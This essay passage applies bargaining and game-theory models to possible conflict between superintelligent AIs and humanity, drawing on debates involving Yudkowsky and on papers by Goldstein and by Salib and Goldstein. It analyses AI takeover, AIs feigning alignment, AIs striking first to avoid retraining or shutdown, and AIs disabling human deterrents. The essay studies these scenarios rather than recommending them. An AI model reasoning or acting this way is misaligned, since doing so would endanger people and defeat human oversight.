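Yudkowsky and D'Angelo also argued about whether humans would hold anything worth fighting over. Yudkowsky gave three reasons for AIs to kill people: people might build rival superintelligences, the AIs might boil the oceans to cool their power plants and computers, and they could use the atoms in people's bodies. D'Angelo answered that atoms would hardly be scarce, that exterminating people would take energy, and that someone who kills an ant indoors doesn't hunt down all the ants outside. In the model's terms, D'Angelo was saying that the AIs would lose more than they gained by taking what humans have. With the original numbers, this is true if humans hold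 less than 1.1% of the prize.

The oceans are a harder case, because boiling them would kill people even if the AIs never decided to fight humans. A settlement would have to forbid such side effects, or the humans' share would be worthless. The basic model still predicts a small settlement for humans, so concluding that they would get nothing requires a further reason.

### Why a small settlement might not last

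Humans might be left out mainly because the AIs might not keep the deal. If the odds of winning and the losses from fighting never changed, the AIs would have no reason to break a settlement that left humans 0.5% of the total, since they would hold 99.5% and could expect only 98.9% from attacking. But the AIs would probably keep getting stronger. If they became certain to win and would lose only 0.01% of the total by fighting, they would gain by attacking whenever humans held more than 0.01%. To leave humans more than that, the AIs would have to bind themselves in advance.

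The threat of preventive war usually gives a rising power a reason to do this, but humans with a 1% chance of winning could not make much use of that threat. Humans would have had more bargaining power when the AIs were weaker, but they would also have been more tempted to start a preventive war then.

The AIs might also distrust the humans. Suppose that humans, if left alone with their 0.5%, have a 2% chance of building a rival superintelligence that takes half of everything. That risk would lower the expected value of peace for the AIs by another 0.01, to 0.985, which is less than the 0.989 they expect from war.

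D'Angelo thought it would be much easier to stop people from building AIs than to exterminate them. If the AIs could stop people at a cost of 0.001, peace would be worth 0.994 to them and they would prefer it to war. Another participant, David Xu, replied that when one side is powerful enough, the easiest way to stop an opponent from doing something is to destroy the opponent. They disagree about whether guarding humans would take more resources than killing them. Guarding them would use resources permanently, as armies do in Powell's model, whereas a war would be over quickly. Even if guarding took fewer resources, people would live under permanent supervision.

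Humans could also receive a share without being party to any deal, if one of the AIs cared about them. Suppose that one of 20 superintelligences controls 5% of the universe and uses 1% of that for people. People would then have 0.05% of the universe without having to verify or promise anything. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI with any noticeable concern for human happiness could satisfy it with a trivial share of its resources, but he doubts that anyone knows how to build such an AI.

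### Reading and being read

Whether humans can read AIs is a separate question from whether AIs can read humans. Ruthenis describes a case where neither side can read the other. The police question three criminals separately. Two of them know each other so well that each can guess what alibi the other will give. They and the third man don't know each other well, so his alibi doesn't match theirs and stands out as a lie. The other two leave him out without meaning him any harm.

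Between superintelligences and humans, perhaps only the humans would have trouble checking the other side's commitments. A superintelligence could study everything a person had written and done, and might predict that person well. It could also check many human promises without reading anyone's mind, for instance by watching people dismantle a chip factory. The premise that humans cannot make checkable commitments is therefore less plausible than the premise that they cannot check an AI's.

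Some deals are possible even if the AI can read people but they can't read it. Suppose an AI wants computing time that people own and can offer them a new vaccine. If it can predict that they will hand over the computing time after receiving the vaccine, it can deliver the vaccine first, and they don't have to trust it. But people would have to rely on a promise not to attack for as long as the AI could hurt them, and its ability to predict people would not make that promise any more believable to them.

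Any superintelligence could offer to teach people how to verify an AI's goals. Ruthenis objects that the AI would gain nothing by bringing in another party to share the prize with, and that people couldn't tell a real method from a convincing fake.

One reader thought there was a stronger case for hope than the one Ruthenis argued against. Some AIs would probably be partly aligned with human interests, the reader argued, and their shared concern for people would be a natural basis for an alliance. The misaligned AIs, with nothing in common, might then form an alliance of necessity, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. If this is right, people could have superintelligent allies that inspect other AIs for them. But a misaligned AI would have reason to pretend to be partly aligned, and the people choosing allies would still be less able than the AIs to detect the pretense.

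### When any two can defeat the third

Humans would have a better chance of joining a deal if their help could decide a war. Suppose that two AIs and humanity dispute a prize, and that any two of the three can defeat the third without losses. No division of the prize is stable, because at least one party always holds something that the other two can take and share.

The following alliances show how this works. Each gives both of its members more than they had under the alliance before it.

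| Alliance | A's share | B's share | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and humans | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B and humans | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

The offers could continue forever, but they would stop if fighting were destructive enough. If three parties hold equal shares, any two of them have two thirds of the prize, so a war that destroyed more than a third of it would leave those two with less than they started with, even if they won.

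Otherwise, the outcome depends on who can make binding agreements with whom. If A and B can bind themselves to take half each, they can stop at the first row. Humans can offer A 0.6 instead, but if A thinks there is only a 70% chance that they will keep their promise, the offer is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to A, less than the certain 0.5 from B. Humans also have to worry that A will turn on them once B is gone. A and B would have no reason to include humans as equal partners, since each AI's share would fall from a half to a third.

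In this example, humans are as useful in a fight as either AI. They lose only because their promises, and the promises made to them, are harder to trust. They could do better by paying A in advance, which they might be able to do while they still own most of the world's computers.

### Would the AIs turn on one another?

One objection, associated with the hacker George Hotz, is that an alliance of AIs would break up after it won. Ten superintelligences might join forces against humanity and promise never to betray each other. Nine of them would then turn on the tenth, and the betrayals would continue until only one was left. Showing each other their code would not help unless they all trusted the hardware, because each would have a reason to lie about what code it was running.

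One reader replied that conflict wastes resources, so AIs would have an incentive to share whatever information helped them cooperate. The reader added that AIs could work out in advance how a negotiation would end. The person defending Hotz's view then asked what would make the AIs respect the result. This is the commitment problem again, which the reader's argument does not solve.

If the AIs can't solve the commitment problem either, the prospect of betrayal might protect humans. Suppose two AIs, A and B, have strengths of 4 and 3, humans have a strength of 2, and the stronger side always wins. A and B could defeat humanity together, but A would then defeat B. If B foresees this, it will defend the humans, because their combined strength of 5 is enough to hold off A.

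Humans get this protection only if they are strong enough to save B from A. With a strength of 0.5, they could not, so B would have no reason to defend them. They also lose the protection if A can bind itself not to attack B. Both halves of Yudkowsky's claim thus depend on the AIs' ability to make binding commitments, which would prevent conflict among them and make human allies unnecessary.

### The colonial comparison

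Ruthenis also argues from history that colonizers from nations with a long record of bloodshed still worked together to enslave native peoples. One reader answered that the colonizers mostly fought each other, and that native peoples took sides. In North America, tribes allied with the British, the French, the Dutch or later the Americans. The reader thought these choices helped explain why the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. Ruthenis then asked how often colonized peoples ended up better off through such strategies. The reader had claimed only that their fates varied greatly, not that they generally ended up better off.

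Both have a point. Rivalry between empires gave some native peoples useful allies, but the alliances often didn't save them once one empire had won. Even the Cherokee lost most of their homeland when the United States forced them west in the 1830s. This resembles the example in which B protects humans only while it needs their help against A.

The history is better evidence about Ruthenis's argument than about Yudkowsky's. Colonial governments could communicate with each other much more easily than with the peoples they colonized, yet they often fought each other, so good communication was not enough for a lasting alliance. But these governments could not inspect each other's intentions or bind their successors, so their wars don't show what superintelligences with those abilities would do.

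### War between AIs and humanity

The cases above treat humans as much weaker than the AIs or as one of three equal powers. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) considers a single conflict between humanity and AIs of roughly human-level power. Goldstein leaves out much stronger AIs because bargaining models aren't useful for conflicts as one-sided as people stepping on anthills. As the gap in power grows, the stronger side's losses from conflict approach zero.

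Goldstein uses a version of Fearon's model in which war destroys a fraction d of the prize. If A wins with probability p, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Both prefer peace if A's share is between

p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

The paper misprints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is B's value for war. If the odds are even and war destroys 20% of the prize, the correct range is 0.4 to 0.6.

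Goldstein gives several reasons why humans and AIs might disagree about who would win a war. They have never fought each other, and much of the fighting might take place on computer networks, where there is little experience to learn from. Biological weapons may not harm an AI. The two sides may also analyze the same evidence differently, and people may assume that an AI could never be more than an obedient tool. In the example above, humans who were certain of winning would demand at least 0.8 of the prize, and AIs that thought the odds were even would demand at least 0.4, so there would be no deal that both would accept.

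Goldstein also expects AIs to become more powerful, sometimes suddenly, which creates the commitment problem behind preventive war. Some of the most obvious compromises would also shift power. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and humans who let an AI improve itself would be weaker too.

A further problem is how destructive a war would become once it started. Human enemies often limit their wars by respecting some obvious line, such as a border or a ban on poison gas. The economist Thomas Schelling called such a line a focal point, meaning a solution that each side expects the other to recognize without discussion. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50%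 likely to do so.

Focal points tend to work when both sides have similar things to lose. One country may spare another's cities to protect its own, but AIs might have no cities or civilians. Their data centers might also be inside human cities, in which case people could not attack the AIs without killing their own civilians.

Goldstein proposes remedies for each problem. Better tests of AI abilities and more research into how AIs work could reduce disagreement about who would win. Limits on self-improvement could slow the shift in power. To create focal points, people could give AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, or publish a list pairing each human city with a computer cluster that people would destroy if AIs destroyed the city. Goldstein also suggests including AIs in democratic politics, because democracies rarely fight each other.

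Two of Goldstein's proposals partly work against each other. One is to design AIs to reason more like humans, so that both sides would make similar predictions. The other is to give AIs very different designs, so that they would find it harder to unite against people. But AIs that all reasoned like humans would also reason like each other, which could make it easier for them to unite.

One reader of the paper doubted that human-level power covers as wide a range of abilities as Goldstein thinks. If AIs passed through that range in a few months, people would have little time to use these remedies.

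### Giving AIs something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest that humans could make themselves worth keeping by trading with AIs. They propose that the law let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations can. Like Goldstein's earlier paper, this one is about AIs strong enough to threaten people but not to defeat them reliably.

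Under current law, an AI is property. If a company finds that its AI has the wrong goals, it will want to retrain the AI or switch it off. An AI that foresees this has a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

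A contract not to attack would not help the two sides, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

A law against deleting AIs might help, but not reliably. Suppose humans make the AIs work for them but must treat them well enough to leave them 1,500, and keep 3,500 for themselves. The AIs would then rather obey than attack and get 1,000. But this works only if the AIs get more than 1,000 and humans get more than the 3,000 they would have by leaving the AIs alone. If the total were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could satisfy both. People might also repeal the law later, since they would only lose by obeying it.

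Trade is different because both sides gain from it. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade earns each side 3 and that an attack would end all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side would have earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking at the start.

This calculation gives a distant trade the same value as one today. If later trades were valued less, no number of them might be enough, although Salib and Goldstein say that this would generally just mean more trades were needed. For example, if each trade were worth 1% less than the one before, an endless series would be worth only 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300. Trade would therefore have to be frequent or very profitable to keep the peace. If the two sides valued the future 5% less each year, daily trades would be worth about 22,000 in total, but weekly trades only about 3,200.

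Even then, each side would do best to attack if it expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights would help here too, by showing them that people intended to cooperate.

There is evidence that trade promotes peace among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These groups had something to gain from each other, but superintelligences might not need anything from people.

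### Would human work still be worth buying?

Salib and Goldstein answer this with the theory of comparative advantage, which explains why you can gain by hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. Alice, a lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings, so she pays an accountant $300 to do them in an hour. Similarly, an AI whose goal was to find as many prime numbers as possible might use all its computer chips for that and pay people to maintain its machines.

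This kind of trade depends on which resource the AI is short of. If it is short of chips, it can hire people without giving up any chips, because people don't need them to live. But an AI short of energy may want the energy that keeps people alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people die.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. If Alice could do her taxes in one second, doing them herself would cost her only about 28 cents in lost work, so she wouldn't pay the accountant more than that. One critic of the proposal argued that AIs could soon create as many new workers as they wanted, each better and cheaper than a person at any given task. People might then be unable to earn enough to live on, even though nobody had attacked or robbed them. AIs that could own property might also legally buy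 up farmland for other uses, leaving many people unable to feed themselves.

Rights could also help AIs become strong enough to stop cooperating. An AI that was unsure it could defeat humanity might trade peacefully for years, use its earnings to become much more powerful, and then attack when it was sure to win. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, the same AI would probably have attacked at once, so rights would at worst delay the war. They acknowledge that delay could still be harmful, because people might have won the earlier war and learned not to build more such AIs.

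They suggest attaching duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight. People could also make war more costly for AIs, for example with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if humanity were losing. In the earlier example, AIs with a 0.99 chance of winning would leave humans at most 1.1% to avoid a war that cost the AIs 0.001. If the system raised that cost to 0.05, they would leave up to 6%. But an AI would have a strong reason to disable the system before going to war.

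The proposal would also work less well if AIs could enforce agreements among themselves. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player, so they don't consider whether AIs would rather trade with each other than with people. An AI that can't trust other AIs has a reason to value human courts and to preserve the society that runs them. As Dai argued, AIs that could hold one another to agreements would have much less need for human law.
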